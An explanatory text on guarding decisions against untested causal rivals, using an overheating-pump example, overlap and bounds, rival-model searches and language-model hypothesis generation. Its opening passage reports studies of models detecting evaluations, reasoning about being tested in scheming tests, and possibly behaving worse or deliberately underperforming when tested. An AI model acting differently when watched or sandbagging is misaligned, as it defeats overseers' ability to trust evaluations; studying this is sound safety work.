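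*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models read records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. A model's score for a record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. The paper summarises these scores as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

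Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's earlier ones. Some of the models' ability to tell tests from real use could come from the mix of records, because about three-quarters of the tests were chats, compared with just over half of the real sessions. But a model that called every chat a test and every other session real would score only about 0.60.

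The figures also depend on which model's conversations are used to represent real use. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. In a separate experiment with six models, which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the models being measured. Li and colleagues correct for this. They also choose the questions separately for each model, since questions that work well for one can work badly for another.

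These numbers measure an ability, since the researchers asked the models directly. Li and colleagues also summarise earlier evidence on whether models think about being tested without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in its scheming tests. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed this awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

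A model that knows it is being tested won't necessarily behave better. It might behave worse because it thinks the harm is simulated, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. The most direct evidence that awareness affects behaviour comes from several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness and found that the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. This shows that the second hypothesis is realistic, and high AUROCs show that models increasingly have the ability it requires. Neither gives the probability that a particular model that passed its tests will misbehave in use.

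### How the choice of inputs sets the rate

The rates of divergence in these experiments depend on the new inputs that the researchers chose, so none of them is a general rate for equally good models. The 100 copies of BERT were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of sentence in HANS. The wide range came from the sixth, which the test's designers had built to defeat the shortcut about shared words. In the photograph experiment, pixelation raised the standard deviation of accuracy to 2.4 points, but a change in brightness raised it only to 0.3.

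In the ink experiment, we can work out where the 26% comes from. Suppose an edit changes whether a digit is large, or moves its ink from the green half of the scale to the red half or back. The effect depends on which digit it is:

- If it is the selected digit, the shape rule and the ink rule always disagree afterwards.
- If it is the digit that the pointer doesn't select, they never do.
- If it is the pointer, they disagree half the time, because half the time the other two digits are of the same size and it doesn't matter which one the pointer selects.

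The average is 50%, exactly the rate Khanzadeh and colleagues found when they repeated the experiment with only pure red and pure green ink. They could have reported 100% by editing only selected digits, or zero by editing only unselected ones. With a full range of hues, the rate falls to about a quarter, because about half of the edits leave the ink on the same side of the scale, where both rules give the same answer.

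The size of the change matters too. Khanzadeh and colleagues also examined three networks designed to let the researchers inspect how each one read a digit. All three were trained on images in which ink matched size. An auditor who assumed that the networks read shapes would have been wrong on 6% of the edits that moved the ink by up to half the scale in total, and on 32% of the edits that moved it by up to the full scale, including swaps.

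Researchers tend to choose inputs on which they expect trouble, which raises the measured rates of disagreement. But copies that differ only in their random seed are a small sample of the models that would fit the data, so they can miss disagreements, as the ink readers did. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative for this reason. Other researchers have developed methods that train models to disagree.

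The pump log has no high-load hours with the pump on low and no low-load hours with the pump on high. The two pump hypotheses disagree about every hour of the first kind but agree about the second, where neither predicts any extra risk. Their rate of disagreement on untried hours would therefore depend on the mix of the two kinds. It would be 50% if the hours were drawn equally from both, but the manager's proposal involves only the first kind, where the rate is 100%.

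## Checking whether the data determine the action's effect

A reviewer who has never thought of the pump-needed hypothesis can still notice that the log has no hours like the ones the manager wants to create. Several checks like this use only the data and the stated assumptions. They can show that these don't determine an action's effect, even if nobody has yet worked out what might go wrong.

### Counting the combinations

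The simplest check is to list the combinations of circumstances and actions that the proposal would create, then count how often each occurs in the data. The combinations that occur are called the support of the data. The manager's proposal would add one combination, high load with the pump on low, that never occurs in the 1,000 hours of data.

Checking one variable at a time would miss this. The load was high in 300 hours and the pump was on low in 700, so each half of the proposal appears often in the data.

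Even if the log includes some high-load hours with the pump on low, there may be too few to estimate the risk of overheating. If there were five such hours and none overheated, a risk of 45% per hour would still be just about compatible with the data, since 0.55^5 is about 5%. By the same standard, ruling out a risk above 5% would take 59 such hours without an overheat.

The count also depends on which variables the reviewer lists. Suppose operators had often left the pump on low at high load, but never for more than an hour at a time. The log would contain many hours of this combination but never a whole shift of it, and heat might build up over a shift. Hidden variables cause the same problem. In the example from Bareinboim and colleagues, every cell of the table had patients in it, but none of the patients whose outcome the treatment would change had received it.

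### When there are too many variables to count

Twenty yes-or-no variables give more than a million combinations, so a log of 1,000 hours would leave at least 99.9% of them empty. Almost any future hour would have a new combination, including hours in which nobody changed anything. The reviewer needs a way to tell which missing combinations matter.

One approach is to measure how far the proposed case lies from the logged ones, but this can fail when there are many variables. Suppose the log also contains 50 readings that are unrelated to one another, such as humidity and supply voltage, and an engineer rescales every variable to variance 1. Between two typical hours, those 50 readings add about 100 to the squared distance, give or take about 20. Switching the pump from high to low adds less than 5. The proposed hours would therefore look barely further from the logged high-load hours than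 those hours are from one another.

A distance that accounts for correlations would flag the pump proposal, because load and pump setting always move together in the log. But it can miss an untested combination of three variables. Suppose a plant has three valves and always runs with either none or exactly two of them open, using each of the four arrangements equally often. Each valve is open half the time, and any two valves show all four combinations of settings equally often, so no two are correlated. The plant has never run with all three open, but that arrangement is exactly as far from the average as the four in the log, so the distance would not flag it.

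Statisticians more often check overlap, which means that in every set of circumstances people sometimes took the action and sometimes didn't. They fit a model that predicts the action from the circumstances and look for cases where the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. In the pump log, the probability of a low setting is 0 at high load and 1 at low load. An engineer who left load out of the model would get a probability of 70% for every hour. Overlap would then look excellent, and the risk with the pump on low would appear to be 1%.

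The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adding variables usually makes it more plausible that the record includes every common cause of the action and the outcome. But the added variables also make the action easier to predict, so overlap becomes less plausible.

Many methods need strict overlap, which keeps the probability of the action away from 0 and 1 by a fixed margin, for instance between 10% and 90%. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) argue in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this assumption is probably stronger than researchers realise. They prove that strict overlap limits how much the cases with and without the action can differ on average across all the variables, and that the limit tightens as the number of variables grows.

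For example, suppose people take an action half the time, and there are 50 independent yes-or-no readings, each "yes" in 60% of cases with the action and 40% of cases without it. Given only one reading, the probability of the action is 60% or 40%. But a typical case with the action has 30 yeses and 20 noes. Each of the ten extra yeses multiplies the odds of the action by 1.5, so the odds are about 58 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

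Fixed rules for choosing the action can also eliminate overlap. *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (2018) gives the example of clinical decision support systems, which advise doctors on treatment. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) describes one remedy, trimming, in which researchers drop the records in regions without overlap. This can give a sound answer about the remaining cases, but the decision may concern other cases. Trimming the pump log would remove all 1,000 hours.

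### Whether the assumptions fix the effect

The next check is to write down the causal assumptions and ask whether they identify the effect. They do if every hypothesis that satisfies them and matches the distribution of the data also predicts the same effect. The best-known result of this kind is the back-door adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(Y | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

The formula averages the rate of outcome Y at each value of Z among cases with A = a, weighting each rate by how often that value of Z occurs across all cases. It requires that no variable in Z is an effect of the action. Z must also block every back-door path, meaning every route from action to outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. Load creates such a path at the plant because it affects both the pump setting and the chance of overheating.

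In their aspirin example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the calculation from three assumptions: an assigned dose works just as a chosen one does, assigning doses doesn't change how severe people's headaches are to begin with, and the assigned dose doesn't depend on severity. The probability of severity z and duration y under an assigned dose t is then P(z) × P(y | t, z), and summing over severities gives the formula. Adjusting for severity can reverse the conclusion. In their illustrative numbers, people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer, because people took more aspirin for worse headaches, but assigning everybody twice the dose would halve the average duration.

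For a pump that is always on low, the formula with load as Z gives

P(overheat | do(pump on low)) = 0.3 × P(overheat | pump on low, load high) + 0.7 × 0.01.

The log can't supply the missing probability, which would be zero overheats divided by zero hours. The formula fails here even though load may well be the only thing that guided the operators' choice. Load and pump setting match in every hour, so a regression can't separate their effects. Software can hide this failure, because many statistical packages drop one of the two variables and still produce a prediction. Whichever they drop, the prediction for the manager's proposal is 1%.

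The engineer could fill the gap by assuming that, for a given pump setting, load makes no difference to the risk. The assumptions would then identify the effect as 1%. But this assumption is false if the pump-needed hypothesis is true, and nothing in the log counts against that hypothesis. The main weakness of identification as a safeguard is that it shows only what follows if the assumptions hold, and a missing rival is often a hypothesis under which one of them is false.

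Markov-equivalent graphs fit the data equally well, so the data can't determine which arrows to draw. Adjusting for more variables isn't always safer, either. Suppose one hidden cause affects the action, another affects the outcome, and both affect a recorded variable. Adjusting for that variable creates a misleading association between the action and the outcome, an error known as M-bias.

### What past changes of regime can reveal

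Records from a time when people chose the action differently may contain information that no amount of data under the present rule would provide. Economists faced this problem when they debated whether governments can use the money supply to steady the economy. Under one theory, output responds to the money supply itself. Under another, part of the natural-rate hypothesis, output responds only to changes in the money supply that people didn't expect. Sargent (1976) proved in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* that models of both kinds can fit the data equally well while the authorities follow a single rule.

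A small example shows how. Let y be the gap between output and its trend, and m the same for the money supply. Suppose the central bank sets m to −0.4 times last period's y, plus a random error. People who know the rule can predict everything except the error, so the surprise is m + 0.4 × last y. Now compare two models:

- In the surprise model, y = 0.5 × surprise + 0.6 × last y + noise.
- In the level model, y = 0.5 × m + 0.8 × last y + noise.

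Substituting the surprise into the first equation gives the second, with the same noise in every period, so no data gathered under this rule can separate the models. Suppose the bank considers a stronger rule that sets m to exactly −1.6 times last period's y. In the level model, the new rule cancels the 0.8, so on average a slump is over after one period. In the surprise model, people who know the new rule expect every change in m, so the policy has no effect on the slump, and 60% of it remains after one period, as it would under any other predictable rule.

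Robert Lucas gave a more general reason to distrust such forecasts in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). He argued that people's decisions depend on the policies they expect, so a new policy changes the relationships that economists estimated under the old one. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, and it implies that a good fit to past data does not justify a forecast about a new policy. Similarly, operators who know that the pump will stay on low might watch the temperature more closely than they do now.

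Lucas and Sargent later wrote that events had discredited the standard models. Governments had run large deficits and let the money supply grow fast, and the models' predictions that this would bring rapid growth and low unemployment proved "wildly incorrect". But both men advocated the competing theory, and the oil shocks make the 1970s a poor test of either theory.

Sargent's *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* describes a more direct test he and Salih Neftci ran. They looked for dates when the rule for the American money supply changed, and found breaks in 1965 and after 1929. They then tested whether each kind of equation stayed the same across these breaks.

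| Break | Significance level, level equation | Significance level, surprise equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| After 1929 | 0.008 | 0.076 |

A low value is evidence that the equation changed. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the level equation fails both times and the surprise equation narrowly passes both times. At 0.10, both equations would fail both times. Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular" and acknowledged that both equations might be unstable.

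*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns the idea into a general procedure. If we know all the direct causes of an outcome, their relationship to it should stay the same whenever something else changes. The method needs data from at least two environments, such as before and after a policy change.

1. Take every possible set of recorded variables, including the empty set.
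2. For each set, test whether its relationship with the outcome is the same in all the environments, and discard the set if it isn't.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every surviving set.

If each test has a 5% error rate, the probability is at least 95% that every variable on the final list is a true cause. This holds only if no change of environment directly affected the outcome or the way it responds to its causes. The basic method also assumes no hidden common causes. With data from only one environment, the empty set passes the test, so the method reports no causes.

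The researchers tested the method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The method had to predict which other genes a deletion would affect, without using the data from that deletion. Six of its eight predictions were correct, while random guesses would have been right 9.2% of the time. Four other methods each got only one or two of their eight strongest predictions right. But this method made only eight predictions for about nine million possible pairs of genes, so the absence of a prediction was no evidence that a deletion was harmless. When the researchers allowed models that fit less well, the method made 21 predictions, and only nine were correct.

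Weichwald and Peters conclude that searching for stable relationships can partly make up for a lack of experiments. How much it helps depends on what changed. Suppose the plant once ran the pump on high for a month at every load. Both pump hypotheses predict a 1% risk throughout that month, so this change of regime would not help tell them apart. Only a period that included high load with the pump on low would help.

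When nobody has changed the policy, Peters and colleagues suggest splitting the data by a variable that the outcome can't have affected. They divided 4,739 American school pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college, then looked for causes of getting a degree. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree showed clear effects. An engineer could also split the pump log by season, but both parts would have the same empty cells.

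Knowing the causes doesn't provide data for an empty cell either. The general version of the method compares environments only at combinations that occur in both. The simpler version assumes effects are linear and extrapolates to combinations nobody has observed. The simpler version could therefore show that the pump matters and still give the wrong risk for the manager's proposal.

### Bounds without causal assumptions

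When the assumptions don't fix the effect, the reviewer can still work out the range of values that the data allow. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that assume nothing about why people chose the action. Suppose the pump had been on low in every logged hour. In the 700 hours when it actually was on low, the machinery overheated 1% of the time. In the other 300, we don't know how often it would have overheated, so call that rate r. The average hourly rate is then

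0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × r.

Since r must lie between 0 and 1, the average lies between 0.7% and 30.7%. This range is 30 percentage points wide because the pump was not on low in 30% of hours. It was never on low in high-load hours, so the risk in those hours could be anything from 0 to 100%. Both pump hypotheses give risks inside these ranges.

Comparing the two settings doesn't narrow the range. With the pump always on high, the same reasoning gives an average between 0.3% and 70.3%. Moving from always high to always low could therefore cut the overheating rate by as much as 69.6 percentage points or raise it by as much as 30.4. For any yes-or-no action and outcome, the range between these limits is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

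An added assumption can narrow the range, but not always at the end that matters.

| Assumption | Average hour, pump always on low | High-load hour, pump on low |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% to 30.7% | 0 to 100% |
| Switching to low never prevents an overheat | 1% to 30.7% | 1% to 100% |
| At high load, low is at most five times as risky as high | 0.7% to 2.2% | 0 to 5% |

The assumption that a low setting never prevents an overheat is easy to believe, but it raises only the lower limit. To approve the proposal, the manager needs an assumption at least as strong as the one in the last row. That row's assumption contradicts the pump-needed hypothesis, under which the low setting is 60 times as risky. The manager would therefore have to defend the stronger assumption, perhaps with calculations of how much heat the pump removes on each setting.

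Even the bounds in the first row rest on the assumptions that the 1% is exact and that one hour does not affect the next. But 7 overheats in 700 hours are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 2%. And if a hot high-load hour left the machinery warmer for the low-load hour that followed, the 1% for low-load hours would no longer apply.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

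Sensitivity analysis is useful when people have taken the action and the back-door formula gives an answer that a hidden common cause might have distorted. Suppose, unlike in the real log, that operators had run the pump on low in 100 high-load hours and the machinery had overheated once. The estimated risk would be 1%. But the operators might have chosen the low setting mostly when the cooling water was cold, and the log doesn't record its temperature.

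Say that warm water multiplies the risk by k. The water was warm in a share p of the hours when operators chose low, and in a share q of all high-load hours. If the risk with cold water is r, the log shows a risk of r × [1 + p(k − 1)], whereas running the pump on low in every high-load hour would produce r × [1 + q(k − 1)]. The true risk is therefore the estimate multiplied by

[1 + q(k − 1)] / [1 + p(k − 1)].

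With p at 5%, q at 60% and k at 20, the factor is 12.4 / 1.95, or about 6.4. The true risk is then 6.4%, above the plant's 5% limit. With k at 10, the risk is 4.4% and the proposal still passes. The risk crosses the limit when k is a little over 12. If the water was warm in at least 12% of the hours when operators chose low, the risk could not exceed 5% for any k, so a few old temperature readings might settle whether the proposal passes.

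The data don't supply p, q or k. An engineer who suspects the water can put plausible limits on them, but limits are much harder to choose for a cause nobody has thought of. The formula also covers only hidden common causes, so it would not reveal that a risk grows when the pump stays on low for a whole shift. The real log doesn't even provide an estimate to correct, and the range for the manager's proposal would still be 0 to 100% if we knew there were no hidden causes.

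## Searching on purpose for a rival that fits

A risk range of 0 to 100% gives the manager no particular reason to expect overheating, since many untried actions would get the same range. The manager needs to know whether a believable account of the machinery puts the risk above 5%. The engineer can wait for somebody to think of one, or search for one deliberately. If the search finds the pump-needed hypothesis, the guardrail can add it to its candidate set.

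### The search as an optimisation

The search needs a hypothesis that fits the data D well and predicts as much harm as possible from the proposed action a. Among all the hypotheses H under consideration, it looks for the one with the largest

P(harm | do(a), H), subject to log P(D | H) ≥ log P(D | best) − ε.

"Best" is the hypothesis that fits the data best, and ε is how much worse a fit the searcher will tolerate. If nobody has decided which outcomes count as harm, the search can instead maximise the difference between H's prediction and the favoured one.

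One standard value for ε comes from confidence intervals. *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models* (2024) uses a threshold of about 1.9, in natural logarithms, for a 95% interval on one quantity. This admits any hypothesis that makes the data at least about a seventh as probable as the best one does. The threshold therefore excludes the colleague's 2% view, which falls short of the best fit by 3.1, but admits the pump-needed hypothesis, which fits as well as the best one.

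### Fixing the prediction and refitting the rest

*Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models* (Kreutz, Raue and Timmer, 2011) applies this idea to models of cell chemistry. Its method, the prediction profile likelihood, starts from the prediction and works back to the parameters.

1. Choose a value for the prediction.
2. Adjust all the unknown parameters to fit the data as well as possible while still giving that prediction.
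3. Record the fit, then repeat with other values.
4. Keep every value whose fit is within ε of the best.

A model with dozens of parameters has too many parameter combinations to sample densely. The prediction is a single number, so this search only has to cover a range of values for that number.

In one simulated example, substance A turns into B and B turns into C, but only C is measured. Eleven measurements spread over 100 units of time limited how much A and B there could be. When the researchers took all eleven measurements in the first 20 units, C was still rising at the end, and the data set no upper limit on the amount of A. The profile was flat, meaning that ever larger values of A fitted about equally well.

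Suppose the engineer's model gives each combination of load and pump setting its own risk. The profile for the proposal is then flat from 0 to 100%, because the log doesn't cover that combination. The log does cover high load with the pump on high, and the profile there limits the risk to between about 0.25% and 2.6%.

But suppose the model has only one risk, shared by every hour. The profile for the proposal then runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%, safely below the plant's limit. The method searches the parameters of a given model, so it can't find a rival that needs an extra parameter.

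### Sets of nearly equal models

Another approach considers the set of all models in a class that fit nearly as well as the best one. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) used such sets to study how much a good model has to rely on a particular variable. They measured reliance by how much scrambling the variable's values increased a model's error, and looked for the lowest and highest reliance in the set.

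Scrambling the pump settings in the log would not change the pump-irrelevant hypothesis's predictions. The pump-needed hypothesis, however, would then assign a 60% risk to about 210 high-load hours, nearly all of which were quiet, so its error would rise sharply. From this large difference, the engineer could tell that the log doesn't settle what the pump does, even before anybody proposed a change.

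In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) count conflicting predictions among nearly equal models. They measure the share of cases in which at least one such model contradicts the favoured one, and the largest share that any single model contradicts. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that work of this kind concerns cases like those in the data, not new kinds of case. This limit matters for the two pump hypotheses because, if the question is whether the risk is above 5%, both measures are zero over the logged hours and 100% over the proposed ones.

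### Training models to disagree

A large neural network has far too many versions that fit the data almost equally well to list, but researchers can train networks to disagree. The methods below need examples of the new situations but not their outcomes. The manager could supply these examples by describing the proposed hours.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one model in the usual way, then train a second to minimise

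error on the old data + w × agreement with the first model on the new inputs,

where w sets how much disagreement matters. To measure agreement, they imagine each model drawing its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the chance that the answers differ. Suppose the first model puts the risk in a proposed hour at 1%. If the second does too, the answers differ 2% of the time and the penalty is 3.9. If the second puts the risk at 60%, they differ about 60% of the time and the penalty is 0.5. No logged hour counts against a higher figure, so training would push the second model's estimate on towards 100%.

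In one test, each handwritten digit had its own colour in the training images but a random colour in the test images. A normally trained model had learned the colours, so it got 12% of the test images right, when guessing would give 10%. The better of two models that disagreed got 90% right. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% on tumour images from a hospital that was not in the training data, but hardly changed on pictures of everyday objects.

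In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train several models together so that their answers on new inputs are statistically independent. They don't make the answers as different as possible, because a model and its exact opposite disagree about everything but rely on the same feature. In their test, every waterbird in the training photographs appeared against water and every landbird against land. They trained two models and used 16 labelled examples to choose the better one, which was right 82.4% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models. Using labelled examples to choose between two ordinary models raised the 34.8% only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the models to differ.

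### Why new random seeds search poorly

Training tends to settle on the simplest feature that works, so two models that differ only in their random seeds often learn the same one, as in the ink experiment. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the rival, 100 runs will all miss it about 90% of the time. A search that penalises each new model for resembling earlier ones doesn't have to rely on such luck.

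Teney and colleagues tested this with collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to give the right answer. A normally trained model used only the handwritten digit and scored about 50%, no better than guessing, when the answer depended on another picture. The researchers then trained eight models together and required them to respond to different changes in the image. Together, the eight learned to use all four pictures. After further training, the best models for each picture scored an average of 84.8% across the four, close to the 85.5% that models reached when trained directly on each version of the test.

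The researchers picked those best models by their test results, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have known in advance which model to trust. But finding a plausible model that predicts harm is enough to justify a warning, even if nobody yet knows whether the model is right.

Tumour images gave a similar result. Retraining only the last stage of a network with new seeds barely changed its accuracy at a new hospital, but when the researchers required the retrained versions to differ, accuracy varied widely, above and below the original figure.

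### Tilting the search towards harm

These methods look for any disagreement, but a guardrail needs hypotheses that predict harm. Bengio and colleagues list how to search efficiently for such a hypothesis as an open problem. They suggest sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature. At temperature T, the sampler raises each hypothesis's weight to the power 1/T, so a low temperature concentrates the sample on the hypotheses with the largest weights.

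Suppose the sampler weights each hypothesis by its posterior times its predicted harm, the product in their first safety rule. Predicted harm is 60% under the pump-needed hypothesis and 1% under the pump-irrelevant one. If the pump-needed hypothesis has a posterior of 10%, it makes up 87% of the sample at a temperature of 1 and 98% at a temperature of one half. If its posterior is one in a million, this weighting makes it only 60 times more common than sampling by posterior alone would, and the sampler would still need about 17,000 draws, on average, to find it. A lower temperature would make it even rarer, because the pump-irrelevant hypothesis now has the larger product.

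The search with a fit constraint avoids this problem because it ignores the prior. It would find the hypothesis that the pump is needed, but it would also accept absurd hypotheses that fit the data just as well.

### Hypotheses from people and language models

The searches so far work only within a predefined class of models. To find a rival outside that class, the engineer needs a source of new ideas.

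The people who run the plant are one source of rivals. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. The engineer could ask the operators to imagine that the plant adopted the new setting and the machinery repeatedly overheated. Because the exercise assumes the failure, people can concentrate on how it might have happened. If an operator writes that the low setting could not remove enough heat, the engineer can express that explanation as probabilities and check it against the log.

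Language models can produce many such explanations. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the possible explanations the models find, using puzzles small enough to list every hypothesis that fits. In one puzzle, the data show which variables respond when one is disturbed, and the model proposes causal graphs that would explain the pattern.

When 160 graphs fit the data, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 each made 160 proposals. Every proposal fit, but many were repeats, so the models found only 71%, 72% and 58% of the possible graphs, respectively. On the hardest logic puzzles, the best model found only 48% of the possibilities. Tripling the number of proposals didn't reliably help.

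The models also favoured simple hypotheses. In one comparison on logic puzzles, none of the seven models found any of the more complex expressions that fitted the data. When the researchers asked for each level of complexity in turn, four models found some, and the best found 17%. All seven date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Chen and colleagues show mathematically why more proposals can add so little. If 20 hypotheses make up 99.9% of a model's proposals, a batch of 1,000 proposals will contain, on average, at most 21 different hypotheses.

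Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, built a system that repeatedly prompts a small language model for possible mechanisms and groups them into families. When the mix of families stabilizes, the system stops prompting, and a larger model selects a main hypothesis and some alternatives. Using simulated experiments, the system found the correct formula in 35% of enzyme tasks and the exact network in 31% of gene tasks. It did better than earlier methods but still failed in most of these tasks. A stable mix reflects what the small model usually proposes, so it can't reveal a family the model never proposes.

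Asking several language models may not help much either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that models trained on similar literature may reproduce the same consensus and errors. It recommends using different data and search methods, and separating the system that proposes hypotheses from the one that accepts them.

That separation also matters for judging simplicity. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) documents cases in which language models proposed more rules than they needed. In one made-up world, where dropants are a kind of gomper, the rule that every gomper is rainy explained all the observations. The model gave that rule but also added an unnecessary one, that every dropant is rainy.

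### Grue and the price of complexity

The main objection to searching for a rival is that the search will always find one. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the prediction that emeralds first examined later will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

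There is also a grue-like rival hypothesis about the pump, on which the pump made no difference until the log ended, but from then on the high setting will always cause overheating at high load. This hypothesis fits the log perfectly and predicts serious harm if the operators carry on as before. A search based only on fit and harm will therefore rule out the present practice as well as the manager's proposal.

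The experiments with disagreeing models had the same problem. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when telling old inputs from new ones is easier than learning a different feature, because the second model can then copy the first on old inputs and contradict it on new ones. When Teney and colleagues required only that their models differ, many relied on one or a few pixels. To get meaningful rivals, the researchers also had to require that the models respond to the kinds of variation found in natural images.

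A more general remedy is to charge for complexity by halving a hypothesis's prior for every bit in its description, as Bengio suggests. If a rival is k bits longer than the pump-irrelevant hypothesis, its prior odds are 1 to 2^k, and the log leaves them unchanged. If the rival puts the risk of the proposal at 60%, the average risk is

(0.60 + 2^k × 0.01) / (1 + 2^k).

| Extra bits | Posterior of the rival | Average risk | Verdict at the 5% limit |
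|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30.5% | Block |
| 3 | 11.1% | 7.6% | Block |
| 4 | 5.9% | 4.5% | Pass |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | Pass |

A guardrail that averages would therefore block the proposal if the rival is 3 bits longer but allow it if the rival is 4 bits longer. With α at 0.004, the worst-case rule would block it even if the rival were 7 bits longer.

For an averaging guardrail, the search must also find more than the most harmful rival. Two rivals, each 4 bits longer and each predicting a 60% risk, have the same combined weight as one that is 3 bits longer. Together they raise the average risk to 7.6%, so if the search stopped after finding the first, the guardrail would wrongly let the proposal through.

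The penalty for a hypothesis's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Goodman noted that "green" looks simpler than "grue" only to people who start with "green" and "blue". Someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green".

In one possible language for the pump, every hypothesis starts with a single risk for all hours, and exceptions add length. Specifying one of the four combinations of load and setting takes 2 bits, and specifying one of eight risk levels takes 3 more. The pump-needed hypothesis is then 5 bits longer, the average risk is 2.8%, and the proposal passes. In a language that starts from the laws of heat transfer, the pump-irrelevant hypothesis could easily be longer, because it would have to include a reason why less cooling makes no difference.

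Translating between two languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, but one bit is enough to change the verdict here. The engineer should therefore choose a language based on well-tested physics before calculating the verdict. In his own solution, Goodman similarly favoured terms that people had already used in many predictions.

### What an empty search shows

If a search finds no harmful rival, that is little evidence that none exists unless the search could have found one. A model that assigns the same risk to every hour can't represent the pump-needed hypothesis, so a more thorough search of that model won't find it.

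An engineer can check every rival in a small enough class. A single rival can raise the average above 5% only if it is at most 4 bits longer than the pump-irrelevant hypothesis, even if it predicts certain overheating. If each rival consists of that hypothesis plus an addition of 1 to 4 bits, there are at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 to check. Checking all 30 can rule out any single rival of this kind. Several longer rivals could still raise the average together, and the result holds only for the chosen language.

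When a sampler or language model generates the hypotheses, the number of proposals limits what the search can show. If 300 independent proposals include no harmful rival, the engineer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals would be harmful rivals. A harmful rival could still be probable, because this result describes only what the generator tends to propose.

The engineer can also test the search on cases where the answer is known. Suppose a colleague prepares 20 artificial logs, each with a different hidden rival, and the search finds all 20. The engineer can then be 95% confident that the search would find at least 86% of rivals like those. But the colleague can only hide rivals that somebody has thought of, so the test may be easier than the real problem.

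Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many rivals both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one search finds 12 rivals, another finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the searches found 16, which leaves about 4. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all the rivals are equally easy to find. Two language models trained on similar literature will tend to find the same rivals, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate of what they missed will be too low.

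## Choosing a test that tells the rivals apart

Once a search has turned up the pump-needed hypothesis, the engineer can look for a separating test, an intervention or measurement for which the two hypotheses predict different results. The most direct test is to run the pump on low for one high-load hour. The machinery has a 1% chance of overheating in that hour if the pump is irrelevant and a 60% chance if it is needed.

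### One trial hour

Suppose the engineer again gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the pump is irrelevant and 0.1 to its rival. The chance of a quiet trial hour is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 93.1%, and Bayes' rule gives these results.

| | Before the trial | After a quiet hour | After an overheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the pump is needed | 10% | 4.3% | 87% |
| Average estimate of the proposal's risk | 6.9% | 3.5% | 52% |
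| Verdict at the 5% limit | Block | Pass | Block |

One quiet hour satisfies a guardrail that averages, although the hour has a 40% chance of being quiet even if the pump is needed. Under the worst-case rule with α at 0.004, the pump-needed hypothesis stays in the candidate set until four quiet hours in a row have reduced its probability to 0.3%. If the pump is needed, the chance of four quiet hours is only 2.6%.

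### Scoring a test before running it

An engineer with several possible tests needs a way to compare them in advance. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by its expected information gain, the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is zero when one hypothesis is certain and largest when all are equally probable. The gain is

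H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result).

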